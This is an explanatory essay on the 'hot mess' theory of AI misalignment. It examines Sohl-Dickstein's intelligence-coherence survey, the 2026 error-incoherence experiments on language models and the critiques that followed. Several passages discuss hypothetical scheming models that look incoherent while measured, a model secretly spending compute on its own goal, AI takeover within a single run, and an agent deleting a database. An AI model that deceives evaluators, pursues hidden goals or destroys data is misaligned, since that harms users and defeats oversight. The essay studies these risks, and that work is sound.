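Visible accidents do give people something to learn from. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that a passenger's chance of being killed on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Many things contributed, but studying each crash and changing planes or procedures afterwards surely helped. A scheming AI offers fewer such lessons, because its first obvious failure may come when it is already too powerful to stop.

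People also have to pass the lessons on. In September 1977, about 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake could be much worse at full power. His warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

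AI developers may find it harder to learn this way than airlines do. An airliner can stay in service for decades, so a repair for one model protects passengers for a long time. A new AI model may replace an old one within months, and it may not make the same mistakes. Lessons about the equipment around the model should last longer. For example, an engineer who has lost a database to an AI agent can keep future backups where no agent can delete them.

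## The 2023 survey on whether smarter things are less coherent

The hot mess theory depends on whether more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein's first evidence that they do was a survey of scientists he knew. He called it a pilot experiment and described its results as suggestive, not definitive.

### How the survey worked

Neither "intelligence" nor "coherence" has an agreed, measurable definition. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that the usual argument for catastrophe relies on the same vague words, so he thought it fair to start by measuring how people apply them. He recruited 14 people who had or were working towards doctorates and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

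Four of the survey's 14 participants each made one list: well-known AI models of varying capability, non-human organisms, well-known people of varying intelligence, and institutions such as companies, governments and charities. The lists contained 60 entities in total. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six sorted them by coherence. The person who listed the organisms also sorted by intelligence, so 14 people filled 15 roles. Hägele and colleagues, who described the survey again in 2026, reported 15 subjects.

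The instructions told the intelligence raters to judge capability and, as far as they could, to ignore how effectively the entity uses it. A brilliant person who never finishes anything should therefore rank high. The coherence raters received a single question in three phrasings:

- How well can one explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimise a single fixed utility function?
- How well does its behaviour fit a self-consistent set of goals?
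- To what degree is it *not* a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

For AI models, the raters were to consider how the model behaves in use, not during training.

Sohl-Dickstein took several precautions against bias. He didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, he let other people choose the entities, and he randomised the order in which each rater saw them. He also asked each rater about only one of the two qualities, so that none of them would think about how the two were related. These precautions make it unlikely that he biased the result, but they don't rule out that the raters shared a misleading idea of coherence.

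### Results

Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's position across the raters. Entities judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent, and this held separately for living things (including people), institutions and AI models. One reader described the correlation as strong for living things and AI models, and moderate for institutions.

When Sohl-Dickstein plotted all the categories together, leaving out some fictional characters from the list of people, the categories were offset from one another. The raters judged AI models far less coherent than living things they considered similarly intelligent. Humans seemed "horribly incoherent" to him, so he thought an AI that was about as incoherent but much less intelligent was doing badly. He suspected that evolution had kept living things coherent, and suggested testing whether survival has a similar effect on institutions. If it does,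 those that have lasted longest should be more coherent than others of equal intelligence.

The offsets are the least reliable results, because people find it hard to compare an oak with a language model or a government. At least one rater ranked every institution as more intelligent than every individual human, reasoning that institutions are made of humans. A reader who examined the rankings noticed that only two of the five intelligence raters had put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, above an oak tree. If the raters ranked AI models too low on intelligence, that would explain part of the gap, because a higher ranking would place the models beside cleverer animals, which raters also tended to consider less coherent.

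The raters largely agreed about intelligence, even across categories, but their coherence rankings often differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein reported that the trend was larger than the error bars on his averages, but he still thought the disagreement about coherence should make people suspicious of what the question had measured.

Random disagreement wouldn't have created the trend. If the six coherence raters had guessed, most entities would have averaged near the middle of the ranking, probably with no clear relation to intelligence. A bigger worry is that the raters may have answered different questions. Suppose three raters thought mostly about the first phrasing and ranked an oak 1st for coherence, a crow 30th and Congress 60th, while the other three thought about self-sabotage and placed all three entities around 30th. The averages would be about 15th, 30th and 45th, an apparent steady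 decline in coherence that comes entirely from the raters who weren't thinking about self-sabotage.

### Whether "coherent" meant "simple"

Several commenters under *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suspected that the raters had given high marks for coherence to anything easy to describe, such as a thermostat or an oak. One objected that simple reactions look like the pursuit of a goal only in a narrow range of settings. A robot that fires at everything blue seems to have the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world, but it would also fire at a blue light projected on a wall, even though firing can't destroy the light.

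Another commenter saw little value in a measure by which an ant is more coherent than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo chooses its moves to win, whereas an ant following a misplaced scent trail can walk in circles.

This is the most damaging criticism. The standard argument for catastrophe is about agents that keep finding ways to reach a goal when something blocks them. An oak is predictable but does very little of that. If most raters took "coherent" to mean "simple", the survey showed only that cleverer things behave in more complicated ways, which nobody disputes. It isn't clear how many raters read it this way. The third phrasing was directly about self-sabotage, and some raters may have given it the most weight.

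A related suggestion was that people judge a thing's coherence from the places where they expect to find it, and that more intelligent things turn up in more varied places. gwern replied that ants live in far more kinds of environment than sloths, and that thermostats work everywhere from space probes to deep-sea vents. gwern thought the raters were instead responding to the variety of things clever agents do, and added that complexity has drawbacks, so humans put up with it only because it gives them power. If that's right, people score badly on coherence partly because of the complex, varied behavior that makes them so dangerous to simpler organisms such as amoebas.

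### Purposes the raters could not see

Sohl-Dickstein himself raised another problem, that observers may mistake a sensible action for an incoherent one because they don't understand its purpose. He suggested that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but that people understand less of what crows do. A commenter similarly argued that general-purpose agents are harder to predict because they have many ways to reach their goals instead of only one or two.

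Experts can make this mistake even when they know the goal. During AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, commentators at first thought one of its moves might be an error, but AlphaGo went on to win that game.

Hidden purposes are less likely to explain the low scores of institutions. Newspapers report what members of Congress want and how they block each other, so few people would mistake a government shutdown for part of a clever plan they couldn't follow. The problem is more serious for animals and some AI models. It would be worst for a superintelligence, because human raters might not be able to tell its mistakes from its best ideas.

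### How the entities got on the list

The result for institutions could also reflect which ones people remember. Sohl-Dickstein asked for diverse institutions rather than famous ones, but volunteers could only name those they had heard of. One commenter thought that intelligence and coherence both help an institution become well known, and that this alone would make the two look opposed.

To see why, imagine 400 institutions in which the two qualities are unrelated. A hundred have both, a hundred are only intelligent, a hundred are only coherent, and a hundred are neither. Suppose people hear about an institution only if it has at least one of these qualities, so nobody lists the last hundred. Half of the 200 intelligent institutions are coherent, but so are all 100 of the less intelligent ones on the list, because otherwise nobody would have heard of them. The correlation among the listed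 institutions is −0.5, although it was zero among all 400.

This objection seriously weakens the result for institutions, but it matters less for the other categories. The commenter who raised it didn't think it applied to animals and plants. It could apply to AI models, since the request was for well-known ones. But the effect arises only if coherence, as well as capability, helps make a model famous, and researchers probably remember models mainly for what they could do.

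The list of people covers only those of about average intelligence and above, because the volunteer who wrote it was uncomfortable naming anyone as unusually stupid. Sohl-Dickstein plotted these people together with the other organisms, so the overall trend for living things may depend heavily on the difference between people and much simpler creatures. One reader thought that the people alone gave Sohl-Dickstein's theory little support, but a real relation would be hard to see with so few people and such a narrow range of intelligence.

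Nothing on the list was more intelligent than a human institution, so any conclusion about superintelligence has to extend the trend well beyond the data. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that the trend might break down at some level of intelligence. One critic expected it to, with coherence starting to increase somewhere above average human intelligence, but admitted disliking this position because no experiment on existing systems could test it.

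### Opinion as evidence about behaviour

A commenter called it misleading to say that intelligence and coherence are inversely correlated, since the survey had shown this only for people's *ratings* of them. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the argument for catastrophe uses the same vague words, but this is only a partial answer. It works against anyone who thinks it obvious that smart things are coherent, since 11 scientists ranked the entities as if the opposite were true. But the argument is about what machines will do, and even an accurate survey of opinion can be a poor guide to that. Many people would say, for example, that a heavy stone falls much faster than a light one.

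The raters' opinions are most informative where they had relevant experience. They knew the AI models of the time and had probably seen some fail in strange ways. But gwern doubted that anyone in the survey was qualified to say what ResNet-18, a small model that sorts images into categories, wants or how coherent it is as an agent. It isn't clear that such a model wants anything.

Despite these problems, Hägele and colleagues used the survey again in 2026, alongside their experiments on AI models. They reversed the coherence rankings and called the result "error-incoherence", their name for the share of a model's error that varies from try to try. The raters hadn't measured any errors, so the shared name makes the two kinds of evidence look more alike than they are. One of the researchers later defended the paper by saying that two of three settings showed a robust link between intelligence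 and error-incoherence, but one of those two settings was the survey.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls this reuse "unserious". That is too harsh for the original pilot study, which stated its limits, but it is reasonable to object to treating 11 people's rankings as comparable to an experiment. The post adds that if the survey shows anything interesting, it is that coherence in the raters' sense is unrelated to how much harm an agent can do.

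The survey didn't ask about harm, but Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a later one could ask how much damage each entity can do. If raters considered the least coherent entities the most dangerous, that result would count against his advice to worry less, even if he were right that intelligence makes things less coherent.

### Proposals for better measures

Sohl-Dickstein wanted a follow-up survey with more varied raters, more entities, and hypotheses and statistical tests registered in advance. He also proposed varying the definition of coherence. For example, one group could judge only how well a single utility function explains each entity's behavior, while another judged only how much each entity undermines itself. If the trend appeared in the first group but not the second, the critics who think raters took "coherent" to mean "simple" would probably be right.

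He would also replace the sorting task with simple comparisons, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. Sixty entities make 1,770 pairs, but many people could share the work, and each person could compare only the things they knew about. Researchers could then calculate Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. On the usual chess scale, if the ostrich scored 100 points more than the ant, about 64 per cent of people should choose the ostrich.

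Better still, in his view, would be to stop relying on opinion. For intelligence, researchers could use the computing power that went into training an AI model, an animal's brain size relative to what its body size would predict, or a person's IQ. Coherence is harder to measure. For living things and institutions, he proposed identifying a resource that limits them, such as food, time or money, and estimating how much of it goes on things unconnected with survival and reproduction or with the institution's mission:

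incoherence = amount of the resource spent off-mission ÷ total amount spent

If a charity with 200 staff has 30 who spend all their time on internal disputes, its incoherence is 15 per cent. Other cases are less clear. Sohl-Dickstein asked whether to count an animal's play as preparation for survival, and whether fundraising is part of an organisation's mission. He hoped the effect would be large enough that such choices wouldn't matter, and said researchers should test this.

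This would improve on asking for opinions, but it would miss some of the self-sabotage that matters most. For example, a government with two farm subsidies that cancel each other out might count both as part of its mission. The measure could also count purposeful behavior as incoherence when the purpose is hidden. An AI that secretly spent a tenth of its computing time on its own goal would score as slightly incoherent.

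For AI models, Sohl-Dickstein suggested measuring how much performance on one kind of task varies with small changes to the task or to the random seed used in training. The 2026 experiments were similar, but they kept each model fixed and gave it the same task many times.

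## The 2026 measurements of inconsistent errors in language models

Sohl-Dickstein had wanted to replace opinions with measurements, and he helped produce some in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for 2026.

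Researchers in 2026 tested whether language models fail consistently, as a misaligned goal would lead them to, or differently from one attempt to the next.

### The formula and a worked example

The measure splits a model's error into two parts and reports the share that comes from one of them:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

If the first of four options is correct, the correct answer can be written as (1, 0, 0, 0), and each of the model's answers can be written the same way, with a 1 for the option it chose. The squared error of an answer is the sum of the squared differences between it and the correct answer, so a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2. The bias is how far the average of the model's answers over many tries is from the correct answer. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their average.

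A model that always chooses the same wrong option has a squared bias of 2 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three options has an average answer of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Its squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12 and its variance is 0.48, so its error-incoherence is 0.48 ÷ 0.60, or 0.8.

| Behaviour on the question | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
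| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| Right 99% of the time | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The nearly perfect model gets the highest score, well above the one that guesses. In this example, the variance is the chance that two tries give different answers. When mistakes become a tenth as common, that chance falls to roughly a tenth, but the squared bias falls to a hundredth, so the small remaining error is almost all variance.

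This happens only when the mistakes are occasional slips on questions the model usually gets right. Suppose another model always answers 99 questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the hundredth. It is also right 99 per cent of the time, but its error-incoherence over the whole set is 0, so the ratio measures something that accuracy does not.

The paper's main results use a different version of the formula, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In this version, each of the model's answers gives a probability for every option. The bias is the KL divergence between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and the variance is the average KL divergence between that average answer and each single answer. The average answer is the geometric mean of the single answers, rescaled so that its probabilities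 add up to 1.

For example, suppose a model choosing between two options gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on one try and 0.1 on the next. Its KL bias is 0.69 and its KL variance is 0.51, so its error-incoherence is 0.42. With squared error, it would be 0.39. The researchers found the same general pattern with both measures.

Asking for probabilities also lets a model indicate uncertainty without changing its answer from one try to the next. A model that gave (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) every time would score 0, while one that picked single options in those proportions would score 0.8. The researchers chose this format partly for this reason, but ordinary multiple-choice answers produced similar results.

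### Models and tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. All are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

Two of the tests, GPQA and MMLU, were multiple-choice. GPQA has graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, and MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, from each of which the researchers took 100. They put ten different sets of example questions before each question and sampled three answers with each set, which gave 30 answers per question. To check that 30 was enough, they took 100 samples from o3-mini and found that the averages over all questions had settled by about 30, though the figures for single questions had not necessarily done so.

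SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Each model worked as an agent that could run commands on a computer, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per task. The researchers ran the whole set 30 times and scored every unit test, which is a small program that checks whether one part of the code works.

For a single unit test, error-incoherence equals the share of runs that pass. If the model's code passes a test in 24 runs out of 30, the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the error-incoherence is 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.8. Over many tests that count equally, error-incoherence is the chance that a second run passes a test the first run failed, which is useful for deciding whether to try again.

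The researchers also asked models multiple-choice questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals or resist disconnection, and compared their choices with the answers that safety researchers would want. In another version, they removed the options and let the models answer in their own words. Another program turned each answer into a list of numbers that represented its meaning, and the researchers measured how widely the answers varied. The open-ended questions had no correct answers for comparison, so the researchers could measure variance but not bias.

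### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors

The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model wrote longer reasoning. The researchers found the same on programming tasks that took more actions. On GPQA, both bias and variance rose with the length of the reasoning, but variance rose faster.

The evidence from the safety questions is less uniform than that summary suggests. For the multiple-choice version, the paper's appendix shows only the question sets with noticeable trends, so it isn't surprising that those sets share a trend. The free-answer results are more convincing because they cover every set. With a few exceptions, those answers varied more after longer reasoning.

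One commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* asked whether the finding was trivially obvious. The commenter reasoned that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, while there is no reason for misalignment to increase with difficulty, so the share of error that comes from mistakes must rise.

A mistake can be consistent. If a model misunderstands a chemistry rule and always gives the same wrong answer, its error counts as bias, even though the model has no unwanted goal. More mistakes don't necessarily mean higher error-incoherence either. On the single four-option question, the model that was right 70 per cent of the time had lower error-incoherence than the one that was right 99 per cent of the time.

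The ratio would rise on harder questions if the model was either always right or always wrong on each easy question but right only some of the time on hard ones. Suppose it always answers 95 easy questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other five. Its ratio is 0. If it then gets every hard question right half the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, its ratio is 0.67. Models plausibly behave like this, but it was still worth measuring.

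A more serious problem is that longer reasoning may only be a sign of a harder question. People's difficulty ratings for GPQA didn't predict how long the models reasoned, but different models tended to write more on the same questions, which suggests that length partly reflects what is hard for a model. The researchers therefore also compared each model's attempts at the same question, dividing them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was nearly the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning. They found a similar difference on programming tasks when they divided the runs by number of actions.

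*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but explains it differently. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the four options, while a long one can justify more. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering it. The post argues that the experiment therefore doesn't support a conclusion about the models.

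This weakens a causal claim about models, but the practical warning still holds. Anyone who uses a model on such questions will see errors that are less consistent after longer reasoning, whether the cause is the question or the model. A simpler possibility is that hesitation causes both the longer reasoning and the inconsistency, since a model that switches back and forth between two options will probably write more and answer less predictably.

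Two kinds of experiment give conflicting evidence on whether longer reasoning itself makes errors more incoherent. When Hägele and colleagues used the models' settings to make them reason longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length alone isn't the cause. But when Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Does thinking more always help?*, lengthened models' reasoning by inserting extra words such as "Wait", the answers varied more. Interrupting a model this way may change how it reasons, so neither experiment is conclusive.

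### Larger models and harder questions

The results on model size are much less clear. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they used took to reason about them. That model has 32 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easier groups but higher error-incoherence on the hardest group.

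A larger model can be more reliable on hard questions even if its error-incoherence is higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.3 on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, a larger model cuts these to 0.1 and 0.05, so error-incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.33. On hard questions, it cuts them to 0.1 and 0.2, so error-incoherence rises to 0.67. The larger model's total error on hard questions is half the small model's, and its variance is lower too, but variance has fallen more slowly than bias, which is the pattern the researchers found.

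The researchers repeated the test with GPQA and with two older kinds of model, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 sometimes gave answers that the researchers' program couldn't read, and it recorded these as an equal probability for every option. This affected the KL and squared-error versions differently. In both sets of Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

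In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM thought the paper's abstract emphasised these results selectively. The abstract states that larger models are more incoherent than smaller ones "in several settings". RobertM pointed out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. He thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise. He concluded that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most experiments.

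RobertM first wrote that coherence increased in almost every experiment, but changed this after David Johnston objected. Johnston noted that Sonnet 4 was more coherent than o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and less coherent on others. He also thought it odd to call the end of a steady trend an exception. He thought the researchers were exactly right when they said on Twitter that the relationship was inconsistent.

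Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He cautiously concluded that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors on a fixed task more coherent. He added that smarter models will do longer tasks, where errors are less coherent, so their errors should become less coherent overall.

The cautious conclusion is well supported, but the prediction also assumes that the work people give models gets harder at least as fast as the models improve. Otherwise, the errors models make in practice could become more consistent, because a better model may need only a short chain of reasoning for a task that takes today's model a long one. People do tend to give better models harder work, so Sohl-Dickstein may well be right, but the experiments didn't test how the two trends combine.

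### Longer budgets and repeated answers

Developers can often set how much a reasoning model thinks, for example by choosing low, medium or high. For Sonnet 4, the researchers used limits from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Higher limits improved accuracy on GPQA and usually made errors slightly more consistent, but this gain in consistency was much smaller than the difference between attempts in which a model happened to think briefly and those in which it happened to think at length.

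Hägele and colleagues suspected that a larger budget helps because the model has more room to notice a mistake and go back. They looked for signs of this in Qwen3 by counting how often it wrote "Wait" relative to the length of its reasoning. On GPQA, they found no clear relation between this rate and error-incoherence. On MMLU, error-incoherence was higher when the model wrote "Wait" more often, perhaps because it was second-guessing good answers. The word is a poor measure of correction, so this test is only weak evidence for or against the explanation.

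Averaging several answers, or ensembling, worked much better. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, divided them into groups, and averaged the probabilities within each group. The largest groups had 32 answers, which left ten groups to compare. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, and the bias stayed the same.

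In the worked example, a single answer had a squared bias of 0.12 and a variance of 0.48. Averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.12 and the error-incoherence to 0.5. With 32 answers, the variance is 0.015, the total error falls from 0.60 to 0.135, and the error-incoherence is about 0.11. Choosing the option with the highest average would then nearly always give the right answer.

But averaging doesn't remove a mistake the model makes every time. Averaging across different models may not remove it either. In *Correlated errors in large language models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that larger models tend to make more of the same errors, even when different companies built them. Averaging is also impractical for most agents, because an agent usually can't return the world to its earlier state and try again. The 2026 researchers expect other kinds of error correction to have a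 similar effect to averaging, but they didn't test any on agents.

### A small model that imitates an optimiser

An optimiser is a process that keeps moving towards the best value of some quantity. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate one, to see whether they would learn where to go before they learned to get there reliably. The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers defined a mathematical function shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point. It had four dimensions and was 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another, like a long, narrow valley.
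2. They wrote an ordinary program that starts somewhere in the bowl and takes steps of fixed length downhill. It produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, or about 80 million examples of a position and the correct next step.
3. They wrote these numbers as strings of digits and signs and trained models to predict them, much as a language model predicts text. The models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters.
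4. They put each trained model at 4,096 new starting points and let it take 2,048 steps from each. The model had to continue from wherever its own last step had taken it, so its mistakes could build up.
5. They measured how far the average end point was from the bottom of the bowl, which gave the bias, and how widely the end points scattered, which gave the variance.

As models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Larger models also followed the correct path for longer, whereas smaller ones eventually could no longer follow it and stopped making progress. Error-incoherence rose along the path for every model, but it levelled off at a lower value in the smaller models because they got stuck. The researchers concluded that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

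RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias that reflects what a system tends to do. He argued that the small models stopped in the wrong place because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were headed somewhere else. He thought the result provided almost no evidence about superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein said the distinction confused him, since a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way.

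A weak swimmer whom the current always carries to the same beach makes a consistent error. Someone who wants to reach that beach would behave very differently if a lifeguard got in the way, but the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. Johnston replied that the experiment is still some evidence that models learn the right target first, and that RobertM hadn't addressed how strong that evidence is.

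The experiment is probably weak evidence, because every example pointed towards the same kind of destination and the models had little opportunity to learn a wrong goal. Researchers like those at MIRI worry about training that fits several goals equally well. A better experiment would use examples consistent with two destinations, then test which one the models chose when the two differed.

The models always chose their most probable next token, so the same starting point always led to the same path, and the variance came from the different starting points. Even the original program couldn't stop exactly at the bottom. Its steps had a fixed length, so it would keep stepping back and forth across the lowest point. A perfect imitation could therefore have a tiny error made up almost entirely of variance, and score close to 1.

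### The size of the error

RobertM mainly objected that the measure hides the amount of error. In his example, a model that is rarely far wrong scores as extremely incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that we would be much better off with such a model. He said that when it pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would differ between copies of the model and over time. He made an exception for a model that developers had trained towards a bad goal.

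He also thought RobertM was confusing two questions. AI companies are working hard to reduce the total number of errors, but they aren't trying to change the proportions due to bias and variance. As models improve, he expects them to act more like optimisers of whatever they were trained to achieve. He wants to know what their remaining failures will look like.

The ratio partly answers this question. If two models fail equally often, copies of the one with more variance are less likely to work towards the same unwanted result. But all the experiments, including those on longer tasks, compare the results of separate attempts, so they can't rule out that a model picks a different wrong goal for each run and pursues it to the end.

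The measure is also limited because good players often randomise. The commenter who raised this objection added that exploration and creative writing require variety too, and that a perfectly consistent model would be nearly useless for fiction. This isn't much of a problem for exam questions, which have one right answer, but it becomes one when people extend the results to work such as negotiation or computer security, where an unpredictable agent may be more dangerous than a predictable one.

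### Scheming models and the case for the evidence

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* also claims the paper basically assumes away deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, because a schemer would consistently achieve a result people don't want, which is bias. RobertM later replied to Johnston that a schemer could look friendly and merely "incoherent" while researchers were measuring it.

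Sohl-Dickstein is right about the definition, but a test can detect bias only where the unwanted behaviour occurs. Suppose an honest model and a schemer both try to answer exam questions correctly, and each makes random errors 1 per cent of the time, so both score 0.99. If the schemer plans to act differently only when it has access to a bank's computers, its chemistry answers will not reveal the plan, so a high GPQA score is nearly useless for telling the two apart.

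Johnston made the best case that the results still matter. He started from the idea, common among people worried about superintelligence, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. A model in a new situation stays capable but may not keep the aim its developers intended. If so, its failures should be consistent. His example was a game-playing agent that learned to move right instead of going for a coin.

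If capabilities don't generalise further, a model in a new situation would more often be confused than competently do the wrong thing. Its errors could be random or depend on unimportant details. High variance and low bias in very capable models would therefore be evidence against the idea Johnston started from. He wasn't sure how good the evidence was, but thought its direction was fairly clear. He also told RobertM that such evidence should make people think misaligned superintelligence is less likely, not just change which kind they expect.

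RobertM answered that he expects both bias and variance to fall as models improve, but isn't confident about which will fall faster. He thought either result was compatible with scheming. That doesn't fully answer Johnston, since a result can be compatible with scheming and still make it less likely.

But Johnston's argument works only if the tests put models in situations where they could act skilfully while pursuing an aim other than the intended one. The coin agent looked well behaved until someone moved the coin. Exam questions and programming tasks resemble what these models had practised, and a model with an unwanted goal would usually have no reason to answer them wrongly. The safety questions come closer to testing this, but they measure what models say they would do. Johnston thought a fair account of the paper would call it "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will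 be more prone to confusion than to scheming. He welcomed the attempt to study the question.

Sohl-Dickstein puts more weight on measurements of this kind, because steady trends in how models improve with size have often held from toy systems up to intelligent ones. He trusts such trends more than thought experiments. He is right about total error, which has followed smooth curves over enormous ranges. But the trend in the proportions of bias and variance is a weaker basis for predicting a superintelligence, because it is much less regular and changes direction between easy and hard questions.

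### How the researchers changed the wording

The author who suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein then announced changes to the blog post. He said the team had written the post much more hastily than the paper, even though more people would read the post, and that parts of it were sloppy. He apologised and said this was his fault, but still thought RobertM was wrong about the paper.

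The changes are easiest to see in the abstract. The conference version describes models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason and act. The revised version describes their failures as becoming more incoherent, and mostly replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". It keeps the claim about larger models "in several settings" and the prediction that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

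The researchers changed the blog post more. One heading originally read "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence", which went well beyond what the experiments measured. They narrowed it to the claim that scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent. They now call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of simply "evidence". They also added a warning that they can measure bias only when a task has a well-defined target, which limits what they can say about open-ended or hidden goals.

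Other writers have adopted the narrower name. *From drift to hot mess failures* uses it to describe a kind of unreliability in current systems and doesn't claim to have found anything new about deception. It says that people had argued past each other because "coherence" means several things and the original paper studied only one of them.

### Badly chosen training goals

The researchers warn that badly specified objectives could come to account for most of a model's errors as it becomes more capable. Greater capability reduces the other errors but does not correct BIAS_SPEC, the gap between what training rewards and what developers want.

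Suppose a model's bias is 0.2, half of it because training rewards slightly the wrong thing and half because the model falls short of what training rewards. If its variance is 0.16, its error-incoherence is 0.16 ÷ (0.2² + 0.16) = 0.8. Now suppose a much better model cuts the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 and the variance from 0.16 to 0.0016. The wrong objective still contributes 0.1, so the total bias is 0.11, and the error-incoherence falls to about 0.12.

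A model with a perfect training objective would have scored high after the same improvement. A trend measured on exam questions could therefore be reversed in a model that companies train to please customers or make money.

### Newer models and further tests

The models in these experiments were already in use by the summer of 2025, and developers have since changed how they train models and use them as agents. The follow-up posts don't test newer models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* reinterprets the existing data, and *From drift to hot mess failures* proposes an evaluation. Anyone repeating the work on newer models should report bias and variance separately, so readers can see whether a higher ratio comes from more variance or only from less bias.

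It would also help to know why a model's answers vary. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation but choose badly because of its values. The writer expects losing track of instructions to explain most of the inconsistency on long tasks, partly based on experience coding with Claude.

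The post proposes repeating each failed run with the important instruction placed just before the decision. If the agent then acts correctly, it failed the first time because it had lost track of the instruction. Researchers would then let the agent ask for more information before it takes a risky action, and see whether it asks and avoids the harm. Only failures that persist after both changes would count as problems with the agent's values. The writer predicts that few would persist, but published the proposal without running the tests.

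## How AI agents fail on long tasks

An agent that misbehaves in only a few of its runs can still act coherently within each of those runs. The 2026 paper compared only separate runs, as one of its authors acknowledged in a comment on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. A takeover depends on consistency within a run, so a single run that pursued an unwanted aim for long enough could succeed even if the next hundred runs didn't pursue it.

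The paper's formula can't distinguish one stray command from a week of sustained misbehaviour. When each run is scored only as a pass or a fail, error-incoherence is the share of runs that pass. An agent that misbehaves in 5 per cent of its runs therefore scores 0.95 in either case, which makes it look highly incoherent.

Long tasks are more informative than short ones because researchers can see what an agent does over a whole day or a simulated year, and whether its mistakes have any combined effect.

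### How long agents can keep working

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for its GPT-5 (August 2025). In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

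A commenter under the same post thought these measurements made the premise of the 2026 paper ridiculous, since the whole industry is trying to build agents that stay coherent for longer. The trend is strong evidence against the idea that more capable models lose coherence sooner on a given task, but the exact figures are uncertain. A correction in March lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

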